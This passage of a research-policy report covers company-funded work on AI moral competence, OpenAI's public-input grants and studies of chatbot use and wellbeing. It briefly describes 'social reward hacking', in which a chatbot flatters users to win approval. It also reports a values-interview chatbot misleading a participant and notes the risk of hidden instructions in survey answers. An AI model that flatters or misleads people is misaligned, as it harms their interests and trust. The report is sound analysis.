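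*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, February 2026), by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers, addresses that last problem. Google DeepMind staff worked on it with academics such as the philosopher Joshua May (UAB Reporter, 2026). The paper distinguishes moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the morally relevant considerations.

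Nobody can simply look inside a model and find its reasons, so the roadmap proposes inferring them from how its answers change. Testers would write new cases that the model can't have memorised, including some that resemble a familiar wrong but aren't wrong. They would then vary the details. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, for example, but a competent model's answer should change if the lie conceals a surprise party and stay the same if only the day of the week changes. The model should also give the same answer in a multiple-choice test as in free text, which some models have failed to do.

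Different cultures may disagree about which details matter, and the researchers don't think a clever test can solve that. They suggest a global effort to write evaluations for particular cultures. May doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, but says future ones might.

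## What came of OpenAI's grants for public input on AI behaviour?

OpenAI's 2023 grants paid ten teams to build ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. Two of the best-documented prototypes did well in small trials. In one, 89% of participants thought their own value ended up in a fair position, and in the other, 93 of 100 people felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the result. Neither trial tested whether the method could resist rigging. OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not bind the company.

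### The call

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test a "democratic process". OpenAI defined this as a process in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and then decides in a way that outsiders can follow. Each winning team had to try its process on at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code. OpenAI planned to choose the winners by mid-July, which gave them about three months.

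Teams could write their own questions or choose from a list of eight. The first was how far an assistant like ChatGPT should adapt to a user's preferences. Others were when an assistant should give medical or legal advice, whether it should offer emotional support, and who should appear when a user asks for a picture of "a CEO". Another was whether answers about women's rights or LGBTQ rights should change with the user's location.

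These questions are all about how a model behaves, not whether OpenAI should release one at all or who should profit from it. OpenAI focused on behaviour because it could alter a model to follow a proposed rule and compare the two versions. It acknowledged that the public might also have a say on matters such as AI's economic impact and the distribution of its benefits.

OpenAI also wrote that the experiments were not binding, "at least for now", and that the answers mattered less than better methods for reaching them. That seems fair for a three-month pilot with a few hundred people. But when a vote has no consequences, nobody has much reason to lie, organise a campaign or pay others to take part, so a successful trial is little evidence of how a process would cope with those problems.

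### The ten projects

Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts on democratic governance chose ten winning teams. Their members came from 12 countries and included lawyers, journalists and peace-building specialists as well as computer scientists.

The nonprofit's tax return does not show which payment went to which project, but its list of payments matches the list of projects well. The project descriptions below come from OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs* page, where the teams share their code.

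| Project | What the team built | Likely recipient on the tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | A store of past cases for judging new ones | University of Washington |
| Inclusive.AI | Online voting for underserved groups | University of Illinois Foundation |
| Generative Social Choice | A short list of statements that represents many opinions | Harvard College |
| Ubuntu-AI | A platform that pays African artists for their part in training models | University of Michigan |
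| Democratic Fine-Tuning | A "moral graph" of people's values | Institute for Meaning Alignment |
| Aligned | Live, large-scale writing of guidelines for models | Energize AI |
| Collective Dialogues | Online discussions that lead to a draft policy | AI to Benefit People |
| Deliberation at Scale | Small video discussions run by an AI | An organisation in Europe |
| Rappler's project | Linked online and face-to-face discussions | An organisation, or two, in East Asia |
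| Recursive Public | A Taiwanese method of public consultation, adapted to AI | An organisation in Europe and a person in East Asia |

The first six matches are fairly safe, because the recipient's name or the team's home university points to the project. The foreign matches are based on locations and payment amounts. Rappler is a news site in the Philippines. Two East Asian payments of $104,000 and $2,000 add up to $106,000, the amount Energize AI received. Recursive Public joined vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic project, with Chatham House, a think tank in London. A European payment of $72,000 and an East Asian one of $38,046 add up to just over $110,000, the same as Harvard's grant. The remaining European payment fits Deliberation at Scale, whose team was largely Dutch.

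By elimination, AI to Benefit People goes with Collective Dialogues. No project then remains for the $106,000 that the nonprofit paid to an unnamed person in the US, so that payment was probably for something else.

Universities therefore received the money for four of the ten projects.

### Writing down a value

The Institute for Meaning Alignment tried to find the values underneath people's opinions. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes its method. Ryan Lowe did most of his work on it as a researcher at OpenAI, so the project was partly a joint study with its funder.

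The team thought that earlier attempts to consult the public had produced principles too vague to guide a model. In Anthropic's exercise, for example, people agreed that an AI should always do the right thing. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the team defines a value as a criterion you use to make a choice that isn't merely a means to something else. If you want a restaurant that is open and suits an intimate conversation with an old friend, only the second criterion is a value.

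Participants first picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks about a ten-year-old son who won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks for a description of the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good thing the rule was meant to protect, or asked about a time when the participant had lived by it, or about someone they admired for doing so. It used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The card "Igniting Curiosity" tells ChatGPT to spark genuine curiosity, and its list includes moments when the user's eyes light up, which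 ChatGPT can't see in a text chat. The researchers acknowledge the broader problem that people describe how a person should respond, and the best values for a machine may differ.

The interview produced a card for 97% of participants, including some who began with slogans. But it could miss what a participant cared about most. One participant began by saying that an abortion would be murder. After several questions about the participant's own life, the chatbot offered a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this would encourage Muslims and Buddhists to follow what the participant considered false religions. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and the participant accepted it only for fellow Christians.

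That reply was misleading, since the study aimed to pool everyone's cards into one guide for a model. The card also doesn't mention the participant's condition. Klingefjord and colleagues present the dialogue as a case of getting past ideology to a personal value, but it does so by leaving out a belief the participant had stated twice.

### Which value is wiser?

To find out how the values fit together, the researchers then asked which were wiser. In their sense, one value is wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first makes clear what really mattered about the second or balances it against other concerns. They did not simply count votes for each card, because that favours whatever is already popular and ignores what people learn over time.

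GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew a link from the old value to the new one for that context, such as advising someone in distress. The values and links make up the moral graph.

The stories are the weak point. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, then asked people whether it was one. In a story about the homework question, a character stops trying to instil discipline and tries to spark curiosity instead, after realising that discipline had always been about achievement and personal growth. A parent who values self-control for its own sake would reject that premise, but the story presents it as a fact. Klingefjord and colleagues list this bias among their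 method's limits and suggest replacing the stories with real changes of mind from participants' own interviews. A good test would be to show other people a story in which a parent gives up curiosity for discipline, and see how many call that wiser too.

### How the graph picks a value

The researchers ranked the values within each context using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A page ranks highly if other pages link to it, especially pages that rank highly themselves. In a moral graph, each value passes most of its score to the values that people judged wiser.

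The homework question involved three values: instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Participants judged curiosity wiser than discipline for motivating a child. They judged neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other, since choosing between them would mean caring about something different rather than understanding the same thing better.

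With PageRank's usual settings, every value starts with the same base score b and receives 85% of the score of any value that links only to it:

discipline = b

curiosity = b + 0.85 × b = 1.85b

family environment = b

Curiosity has 48% of the total and the other two have 26% each, so a model using this graph would answer the parent by looking for ways to interest the boy in the work.

Family environment gets the same score as discipline, although nobody judged it less wise than another value. Its score is low only because it has no links. Ranking all three values in one list would therefore be unfair, which is a good reason to rank values separately for each context. A question about constant arguments at home could still lead to the family value.

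Now suppose that participants had also judged a healthy family environment wiser than curiosity. Curiosity and family environment would then have one incoming link each, so counting links would give a tie. PageRank breaks it:

family environment = b + 0.85 × 1.85b ≈ 2.57b

The shares become 18% for discipline, 34% for curiosity and 47% for family environment. People who preferred curiosity to discipline have in effect helped family environment, because their judgment passes along the chain. This works only if "wiser than" carries over from one step to the next, an assumption the researchers say needs more testing.

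In a demonstration, GPT-4 used the finished graph to reply to a parent whose child didn't want to take Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders. For each message, it described the moral context, found the closest context in the graph, fetched the winning card and wrote a reply that followed the card's list. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they couldn't say whether people would prefer the result.

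### What 500 Americans thought of it

The team recruited 500 people who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants typically took 15 minutes, and together they produced 85 distinct values and 100 links, each marking one value as wiser than another. The links formed only one small loop, in which each value is wiser than the next and the last is wiser than the first. The researchers take this as a sign that Americans share a sense of which values are wiser, even on abortion. But with so few links, a loop had few chances to form.

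About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. When the researchers showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% agreed that theirs was fairly placed. Three quarters said they had gained respect for other participants. The team also ran two consultations, with 300 people each, on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. The moral graph scored higher on every question about the process.

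Satisfaction is a limited measure, though, because people may be pleased with a chatbot that spends 15 minutes asking about their lives and then kindly summarises their values, whatever happens to those values afterwards.

The most interesting result is that a value held by women with relevant experience rose in the rankings without anyone naming them as experts in advance. Some participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they stated most often was "Informed Autonomy". It rose towards the top of the PageRank list as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. If the method did this reliably, it would be a real advantage over polling, but so far the result covers one value on one topic.

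### Statements that represent a group

In ordinary voting, people can only choose among options that somebody has already written down. In the Brexit referendum, for example, nobody could vote for a compromise. The Harvard team addressed this limit in *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) by letting a language model write the options.

The model has two jobs. It predicts how highly each participant would rate any new statement, based on what that person wrote in a survey, and it writes statements that a given group would rate highly. A voting rule then decides which statements to keep. Suppose there are 100 participants and the aim is a list of five statements, so that each one stands for 20 people. The process runs like this:

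1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. Put it on the list and assign it to the 20 people who like it most.
3. Set those 20 people aside and repeat with everyone else, until nobody is left.

The researchers prove that this process is fair in a particular sense. If at least 20 people would all rate some statement 3 out of 4 or higher, at least one of them will end up with a statement that they rate 3 or higher. The same holds for every other rating and for every possible statement, including ones the model never produced.

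The proof starts with the round in which the first member of the group gets a statement. The whole group is still available at that point, so the process could choose the group's favourite, which at least 20 people would rate 3 or higher. It chooses a statement that does at least as well by that measure, so all 20 people who receive it, including that member, rate it 3 or higher.

The guarantee stops the process from ignoring a large group completely, but it can be met when only one member out of 20 is satisfied. The researchers show that a stronger rule, which would forbid any result that a whole group would rather replace with another statement, is sometimes impossible to meet.

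The guarantee also assumes that the language model does both jobs perfectly, which real models don't. When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 everyone's views at once, it tended to write bland statements meant to suit everybody. They got better statements by first grouping people with similar opinions and asking for one that suited the group. As models improve, the results should get closer to the guarantee without any change to the proof.

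### The pilot on personalisation

For the grant, Fish and colleagues chose the first question on OpenAI's list, about adapting chatbots to their users. On 1 and 2 November 2023 they surveyed 100 US residents, ran the process on their answers, and asked 100 new people to rate the five resulting statements. The 200 participants were fewer than the 500 OpenAI had required, and the work took place after the deadline for reports. OpenAI still presented the project among its ten grant projects.

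Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data. The fifth said that a chatbot must not give false or misleading information. The repetition surprised the researchers, so they read the original answers to check that the model had not invented the theme. They found that 72 of the 100 people had raised privacy, user control or both, although the survey's introduction had not prompted them to.

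In the second survey, 93 of the 100 people said that their assigned statement captured their full opinion "mostly" or "perfectly". With a sample of 100, the true figure for similar people could be between about 86% and 97%, so the sample size matters less than how the researchers assigned the statements. They first collected each person's ratings of all five statements and then matched people to statements to get the best overall fit, which makes a good fit more likely and partly explains why each group clearly preferred its own statement. The topic also turned out to be an easy one, since few people object to controlling their own data.

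Fish and colleagues later tested the method on a harder topic, abortion policy. Of 100 people, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, and only one felt less than "well" represented. This suggests that the method can handle disagreement, because it doesn't need everyone to accept the same statement. In a follow-up, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia used the algorithm to set the number of statements instead of fixing it in advance.

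The researchers say the method isn't ready for high-stakes decisions. They haven't protected it against participants who hide instructions to the language model in their survey answers, and the model may be biased against some groups or opinions.

### Precedents and voting tokens

The University of Washington team expected people to agree on particular cases more easily than on general principles. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) sets out a procedure, modelled on courts, for deciding a new case by finding similar past cases, choosing which apply as precedents, and following them. A chatbot helping the man with the dying mother might find one case in which a patient had asked not to hear her chances and another in which a patient needed time to settle her affairs. It would then have to decide which case his mother's resembles more.

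For OpenAI's programme, the team held workshops in which experts identified the considerations that matter in specific scenarios. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author now works with the team, argues that this approach lets people with different principles agree on answers. The moral graph team objects that somebody has to choose the experts beforehand, a step its own method avoids.

The Illinois team's Inclusive.AI gives people tokens to spend on statements, so that they can show how strongly they feel. One of its voting methods was quadratic voting, in which the number of tokens needed is the square of the number of votes, so one vote takes one token, two take four and three take nine. Someone with 100 tokens could cast ten votes for one statement or five votes for each of four. A minority that cares a lot about one issue can therefore outvote a larger group that hardly cares,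 but must use many of its tokens to do so. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) reports that participants found their contributions meaningful, especially when quadratic voting was combined with equal voting power, and that this combination helped minority voices. These findings are about how fair the process felt. The team has suggested adding the tool to ChatGPT so that users could challenge an answer and discuss it together.

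Other projects showed how hard it is to reach everyone. Rappler's team had trouble transcribing discussions because speech recognition software worked poorly in Tagalog and other Filipino languages. Several teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than most. This could skew the results of both pilots described above, which recruited through the website Prolific.

Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, interviewed some of the teams and criticised six assumptions behind the programme: that participation must work at a large scale, concern a single model, take a single form, produce abstract principles, end in consensus and involve a representative public. The criticism of scale and representativeness is fair to OpenAI, which had asked for both in its call. The critique as a whole fits some of the teams less well.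 The Washington project exists because its members distrust abstract principles, and the Harvard method keeps several opinions instead of seeking consensus. Moats and Ganguly also suggest that technology companies might not be the right organisations to run public participation at all, an objection that no team could answer by improving its method.

### Reasons instead of verdicts

The Duke project's algorithms predict which option a person would choose. Most of the public input projects instead collected the considerations behind a choice, or a statement that a group can accept. In the case of the dying mother, a model like Duke's might estimate that 60% of people would tell her the truth. A moral graph might instead return a value, such as finding out what she wants to know, which the son can act on or dispute.

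Values cards can also show differences between people who make the same choices. People in the Duke interviews held heavy drinking against a kidney patient for different reasons, so they would produce quite different cards even if they chose the same way.

Reasons, however, are harder to check than predictions. If an algorithm predicts that Dana will choose patient A, her next choice shows whether it was right. There is no comparable test of whether curiosity is wiser than discipline, so Klingefjord and colleagues had to ask people whether they were satisfied. The Harvard method falls in between. It still predicts people's ratings, but new participants can rate the finished statements to test those predictions. The Harvard team names the Duke team's kidney algorithm as a related approach.

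The moral graph is still descriptive, because it records which values a majority considers wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that it has no ultimate foundation, but argue that moral learning doesn't need one, because each step only has to improve on the one before. A critic could reply that a majority may mistake a step backwards for an improvement.

People change their minds, which is a problem for all of these projects. The Duke team found that this limits how accurate predictions can be, and OpenAI reported that many of the teams it funded saw public opinion shift often, sometimes from one day to the next. A company that wants its rules to reflect the public's views therefore has to decide how often to ask. In Collective Dialogues, on average, 85% of participants backed a clause saying that the policy they had chosen should be expanded and updated regularly.

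## What has company-backed research on users' wellbeing found?

In a month-long experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up slightly lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The experiment couldn't show that ChatGPT caused this, because participants chose how long to talk. The conditions that researchers assigned at random, such as whether ChatGPT spoke or wrote, made only small differences.

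OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised about $14 million for outside research on wellbeing, roughly eight times what OpenAI's nonprofit spent on moral questions and public input in 2022 and 2023. No findings from this research had appeared by December 2026.

### Pleasing users and doing them good

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a flattering answer may get a better rating than a useful one. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, discuss the resulting problem of "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot might flatter users or mirror their moods to win their approval and leave them worse off in the long run. This is hard to distinguish from helpful influence. A chatbot that urges a discouraged language learner to keep going is also trying to influence what the learner wants, but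 to serve a goal the learner chose.

Whether someone is worse off depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have three main accounts of this. Suppose Ruth, a widow, talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening. She enjoys it and wants to do it, but she has stopped going to her choir.

On the pleasure account, a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure and little suffering, so Ruth is better off if her evenings are happier than they were. On the desire account, a life goes well if the person gets what they want, usually meaning what they would want if they knew the facts and thought it over. Ruth is better off unless, on reflection, she would rather be at choir. On the objective goods account, some things, usually including friendship, knowledge and control over one's own life, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, so Ruth has lost something even if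 she never misses it.

Chatbots complicate all three theories of wellbeing. If wellbeing is pleasure, flattery can be pleasant without being good for the user. If it is getting what you want, a product that people use daily can change their wants, so satisfying them is weaker evidence of benefit. If it consists of objective goods, someone has to decide which goods count, and that is an uncomfortable role for a company.

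### The trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 2,539 US adults, of whom 981 finished. Each received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and was told to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: one that only wrote, one that spoke in a neutral, professional manner, and one that spoke in a warmer, more expressive manner. They also randomly assigned people to discuss a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), a non-personal one (such as how historical events shaped technology), or anything they liked. This made nine groups, and about 109 people in each finished the study.

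The trial had four main outcomes, all from questionnaires:

- **Loneliness** covers how isolated people feel. It fits the pleasure account best, since it is about feelings.
- **Socialising** covers how often and how well people connect with family and friends. Scoring a drop as a loss, even for someone who would rather be alone, assumes that company is an objective good.
- **Emotional dependence** covers distress at being without the chatbot and a sense of needing it. This is partly suffering and partly a loss of independence.
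- **Problematic use** covers compulsive use that damages other parts of life. The desire account explains best why that is bad, because compulsive users often do what they would rather not.

None of the four asks whether people were satisfied with their lives or got what they wanted from the month.

On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socialising less, though both changes were under a tenth of a point. As in Ruth's case, the month was a gain on the pleasure account but might be a loss on the objective goods account, though here both would be small. ChatGPT may not have caused either change, since a holiday or a change of season could have produced the same result. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can show which version of ChatGPT is worse for people, but not whether they would be better off without it.

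### What random assignment showed

The table gives the estimated effects in points on each scale. The last column compares people who chose to spend different amounts of time, so its figures are correlations.

| Outcome | Typical starting score | Neutral voice vs text | Warm voice vs text | Personal vs open topics | Heavier vs average daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
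| Socialising (0–5) | 3.23 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

"Heavier" means one standard deviation above the average, roughly the gap between a typical participant and a fairly keen one.

These effects are small. The largest from random assignment, −0.11 for the warm voice, is equivalent to one person in nine scoring a full point lower on dependence and everyone else scoring the same. Still, the text version came out worse on three of the four measures, which is surprising because many people worry that a warm, human-sounding voice will make users dependent.

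The researchers held daily time constant when they calculated these numbers, but the voices also made people talk for longer. Daily time was 6.16 minutes with the warm voice and 5.56 with the neutral one, compared with 4.35 with text. Holding time constant therefore removes part of the voices' effect. A company deciding whether to release a warmer voice would want to count the extra time, which would make the results less favorable.

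The voices' advantages also faded as people talked for longer. Heavier users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavier users of text.

Another concern is that only 39% of those enrolled finished. The researchers excluded people who skipped the daily task three days running, sent too few messages, or didn't stick to the version they had been given. If the warm voice irritated some people into quitting, the people left in that group would be the ones who liked it. The nine groups ended up with similar numbers, which is mildly reassuring.

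One of the bigger effects was outside the main comparisons. People whose chatbot had a voice resembling the opposite sex ended the study lonelier, by 0.17 points, and more dependent, by 0.16. Fang and colleagues tested many traits this way, so some results will be due to chance. This one is more believable than most because they assigned the voices at random, which also makes it easy to check.

### What time spent can and can't tell us

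The last column shows the finding that drew attention. People who spent more time with ChatGPT had worse scores on all four outcomes, regardless of the version or topic.

The researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores, age and gender, which addresses the objection that people who were already lonely use chatbots more. The adjustment doesn't account for events during the month, such as a breakup in week two that might make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk to ChatGPT more. Dependence itself also very likely increases use, because people who feel they need the chatbot will use it more.

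Phang and colleagues found links between socialising and ChatGPT use in both directions. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to socialise less by the end (−0.22). The second correlation means that time spent on ChatGPT accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in how their socialising changed. Yet people who socialised little at the start tended to socialise more by the end, perhaps only because unusually low scores tend to move back towards the average.

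Fang did not want readers to conclude that more chatbot use is necessarily bad for people, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. That caution seems right. A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning how much people use a chatbot, including not at all.

The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and even the heaviest users averaged under 28 minutes. Ruth's hour every evening is more than twice that. Four weeks may be too short for dependence to develop, and the researchers first measured it after a week of use, so they would have missed any increase before then.

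### Three million conversations

Phang and colleagues used OpenAI's own records to study heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for live spoken conversation. They defined "power users" as people who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample of other voice users.

A language model answered up to 25 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user sought support or whether ChatGPT used a pet name like "honey". No person read the conversations. The team ran about 36 million of these checks on more than 3 million conversations, all in English. It also received 4,076 responses to a short survey that asked, among other things, whether users considered ChatGPT a friend.

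Emotional use was rare and very unevenly spread across users. Even among about 6,000 power users, most set off a typical check in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few set it off in more than half. Power users were more likely than others to set off each check. A separate analysis by Anthropic staff found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations were emotional or personal (summarised in Vota, 2026, *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*).

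If chatbots badly harm one user in a hundred, a survey of 1,000 users would include about ten of those harmed, and an average over all users would mostly hide the harm.

People who called ChatGPT a friend also had more emotional conversations with it, which suggests that the automated checks detect something real. But the matched group had only about 400 people, all of whom chose to answer the survey. The records also can't show whether ChatGPT draws people into emotional conversations or whether people come to it wanting them.

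In an earlier sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, voice conversations set off most of the checks three to ten times as often as text ones. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, text conversations were at least as emotional as spoken ones. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. Someone with only OpenAI's records might have concluded that voice itself made conversations more emotional.

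### A joint study, not a grant

The same 11 people wrote both papers, seven from MIT and four from OpenAI. OpenAI says that MIT's researchers ran the trial and its own researchers led the analysis of conversations. OpenAI supplied the specially configured accounts and removed personal information from the data before passing it to MIT.

This was a joint study, with no sign of a grant. The trial paper's acknowledgements name a statistician, two reviewers and the participants, but no funder. MIT Media Lab's *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing* also describes the studies as work by researchers at both organisations. Participants got $100 each for finishing, about $98,000 in all, but it isn't clear who paid them.

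OpenAI staff helped choose the questions, but the papers report results that are awkward for the company, including a link between heavy use and dependence.

### OpenAI's mental-health grants

In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million to outside researchers, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI asked for datasets, tests and insights that could inform its safety work. Researchers had less than three weeks to apply.

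The suggested topics were mostly about recognising and responding to distress. They included:

- how people express distress or delusion in different cultures and languages;
- whether a model's safeguards hold up against slang;
- how to adjust the tone of answers for teenagers;
- whether stigma about mental illness affects a model's recommendations;
- how models respond to images related to eating disorders;
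- how to support people who are grieving.

OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications and had notified the winners by 28 January 2026. If every grant had been for the full $100,000, there would have been 20, or about one for every 50 applications. OpenAI's update didn't name the recipients, and they won't appear on the nonprofit's tax return because the money came from OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company.

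UC Riverside's *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms* (2025) calls the programme "grantwashing", meaning that a company spends very little on research that can't succeed because the company withholds the information and resources the research needs. OpenAI announced the grants a week after its lawyers argued that it was not to blame for a California teenager's suicide.

The complaint that the grants are too small is strong. The largest would barely have covered the payments to participants in the MIT trial, with almost nothing left to pay researchers. The complaint about access to information is fair for studies of how people really use chatbots, because OpenAI offered money but did not mention access to conversations in its call. It's weaker for the topics OpenAI listed. For example, a researcher can use an ordinary account to test whether ChatGPT understands slang for self-harm.

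Tech Policy Press' *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms* proposes that AI firms give 3% to 5% of their yearly research budgets to independent work. The Human Genome Project set aside the same share in 1990 to study the ethical, legal and social questions that genetics raised.

### Bigger grants in 2026

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million for research on people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project, ten times the earlier limit. OpenAI was due to tell the winners by 13 November 2026. They must send the company a final report but don't have to publish. That same week it pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the network's teams will control their own conclusions and that negative findings will be published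 too. OpenAI's *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026) offers €500,000 to charities and research organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Anthropic announced its own $5 million programme in August 2026. Vota reports that typical awards are $500,000 to $1.5 million, enough for three to ten teams, and that Anthropic will not veto or delay findings. Grantees build and publish open-source evaluations, which are standard tests that any developer can run on its models.

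In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic explains why wellbeing tests are hard to write. Advice about diet and exercise may be fine for most people who want to lose weight, but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder 20 messages earlier. A test that looks at one answer at a time would miss this, so Anthropic asks for long, realistic conversations, at least 100 of them as a rough guide, with clinical experts checking the marking.

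Less is public about spending by Google, Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft AI paid for the part of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) in which people rated chatbot conversations about mental health, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the rest. One of the researchers works for Microsoft. Google helped produce a guide to using AI in mental-health programmes, listed as eMHIC's *Mental Health & AI Field Guide*, but it is about delivering care rather than how chatbots affect their users.

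### Preventing harm or promoting something good

Nearly all of this work is about preventing harm. In the MIT trial, three of the four outcomes are undesirable ones. Anthropic's guidance says a model can fail by giving a harmful answer or by refusing a request it should have helped with. Those are sensible tests, but an assistant could pass them and still make its users a little worse at thinking for themselves. Detecting that would require a separate test.

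Some of the topics are closer to the question of what an assistant should promote. One of the nine on OpenAI's mental-health list is how AI could encourage "healthy, pro-social behaviors". Anthropic's examples, as Vota lists them, include measuring whether a chatbot's answers are designed to keep people talking rather than to serve their interests. OpenAI's teen programme goes furthest. Its priorities include agency, identity, empathy, friendship and belonging, which are objective goods of the kind Ruth might lose without noticing.

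Even the teen programme is about how AI affects these goods, not which of them an assistant should put first. Suppose a 15-year-old has fallen out with her best friend and asks a chatbot to write an apology. A good apology might save the friendship tonight. Helping her find her own words might do more for her judgment, but she could give up and send nothing. A study can measure both effects, but which matters more is a normative question, and the published calls don't cover it.

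Among the funded projects, the moral graph came closest to studying users' wellbeing, but its team didn't check whether advice based on people's stated values helped anyone.

Researchers could run that check without a settled theory of wellbeing. They could randomly give people one of two assistants, one that answers personal questions directly and one that first asks users what they think. Three months later, the researchers could ask participants how each decision turned out, whether they stood by it, and how well they handled the next one alone.

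## Has any of this research changed the companies' models or rules?

The clearest change came from OpenAI's own research. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people to judge answers to contested questions, then reworded the Model Spec's passage on political content. The grants are much harder to connect to any rule. OpenAI's 2023 grants for public input led it to set up a new team, and its main published accounts of changes to the Model Spec don't mention the Duke project. Philosophers have had the most visible effect at Anthropic, where two of them led the writing of the company's behaviour document.

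### Four grades of evidence

Companies like to say that outside research "informs" their work, which could mean a rewritten rule or one employee who read a paper. Suppose a philosopher publishes an argument that a chatbot should find out what a dying woman wants to know before it advises her son. Evidence that the paper influenced a company could come in four grades:

1. The company cites the paper.
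2. The company credits the paper with informing a decision.
3. A rule or training method changes in the way the paper proposed. For example, the company starts training its models to ask about the mother's wishes first.
4. Anyone can trace the change, because an older version of the rules lacks the instruction and a newer one has it.

A company can easily credit research it funded, and it looks good for having listened. A rule that matches the research can be a coincidence, since many people without grants also think a chatbot should ask before it advises. So a strong case that the research had an effect needs both the credit and the matching change.

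The table applies the test to the grants, and to some work that no grant paid for.

| Work | Cited | Credited with a decision | Change matches the proposal | Traceable between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke project | No known mention | No known credit | None known | No |
| Democratic Inputs grants | Yes | Yes, with the creation of a team | None known | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic wellbeing grants | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |
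| MIT and OpenAI study of ChatGPT use | Yes, OpenAI co-wrote it | Not in the release notes | Possibly, on emotional reliance | The rule is, its origin isn't |
| Advice from mental health experts | Yes, without names | Yes, with a model update | Unclear, as the advice is private | No |
| OpenAI's own survey of the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on political content |
| Philosophers employed by Anthropic | Yes, as authors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

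### The Duke project

OpenAI doesn't mention Duke in its January 2024 account of what it learned from its grants for public input, its August 2025 report on the survey, or its release notes on the four Model Spec updates between September 2025 and August 2026.

That is only a small part of what OpenAI publishes. It also publishes research papers and, with each major model, a safety report called a system card. One of those may cite the Duke team.

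OpenAI could also have used the work without citing it. The Duke researchers proposed ways of modelling people's judgments, which would more naturally affect how a company trains or tests a model than its rules. In its March 2026 essay on the Model Spec, OpenAI explains that the document describes the behaviour it wants and leaves out the training recipes that produce it, so the Model Spec would look the same even if an engineer had built an internal test from the kidney questions.

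### From the grants to a team inside OpenAI

The Democratic Inputs grants get much more attention. When OpenAI reported on the ten projects in January 2024, it also announced a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers. The team would build a system for collecting the public's views and encoding them in OpenAI's models. It would also keep working with the grant teams, including on pilots that would use their prototypes to steer the models.

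This counts as credit, but for a staffing decision. At the time, VentureBeat ran an article titled *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*.

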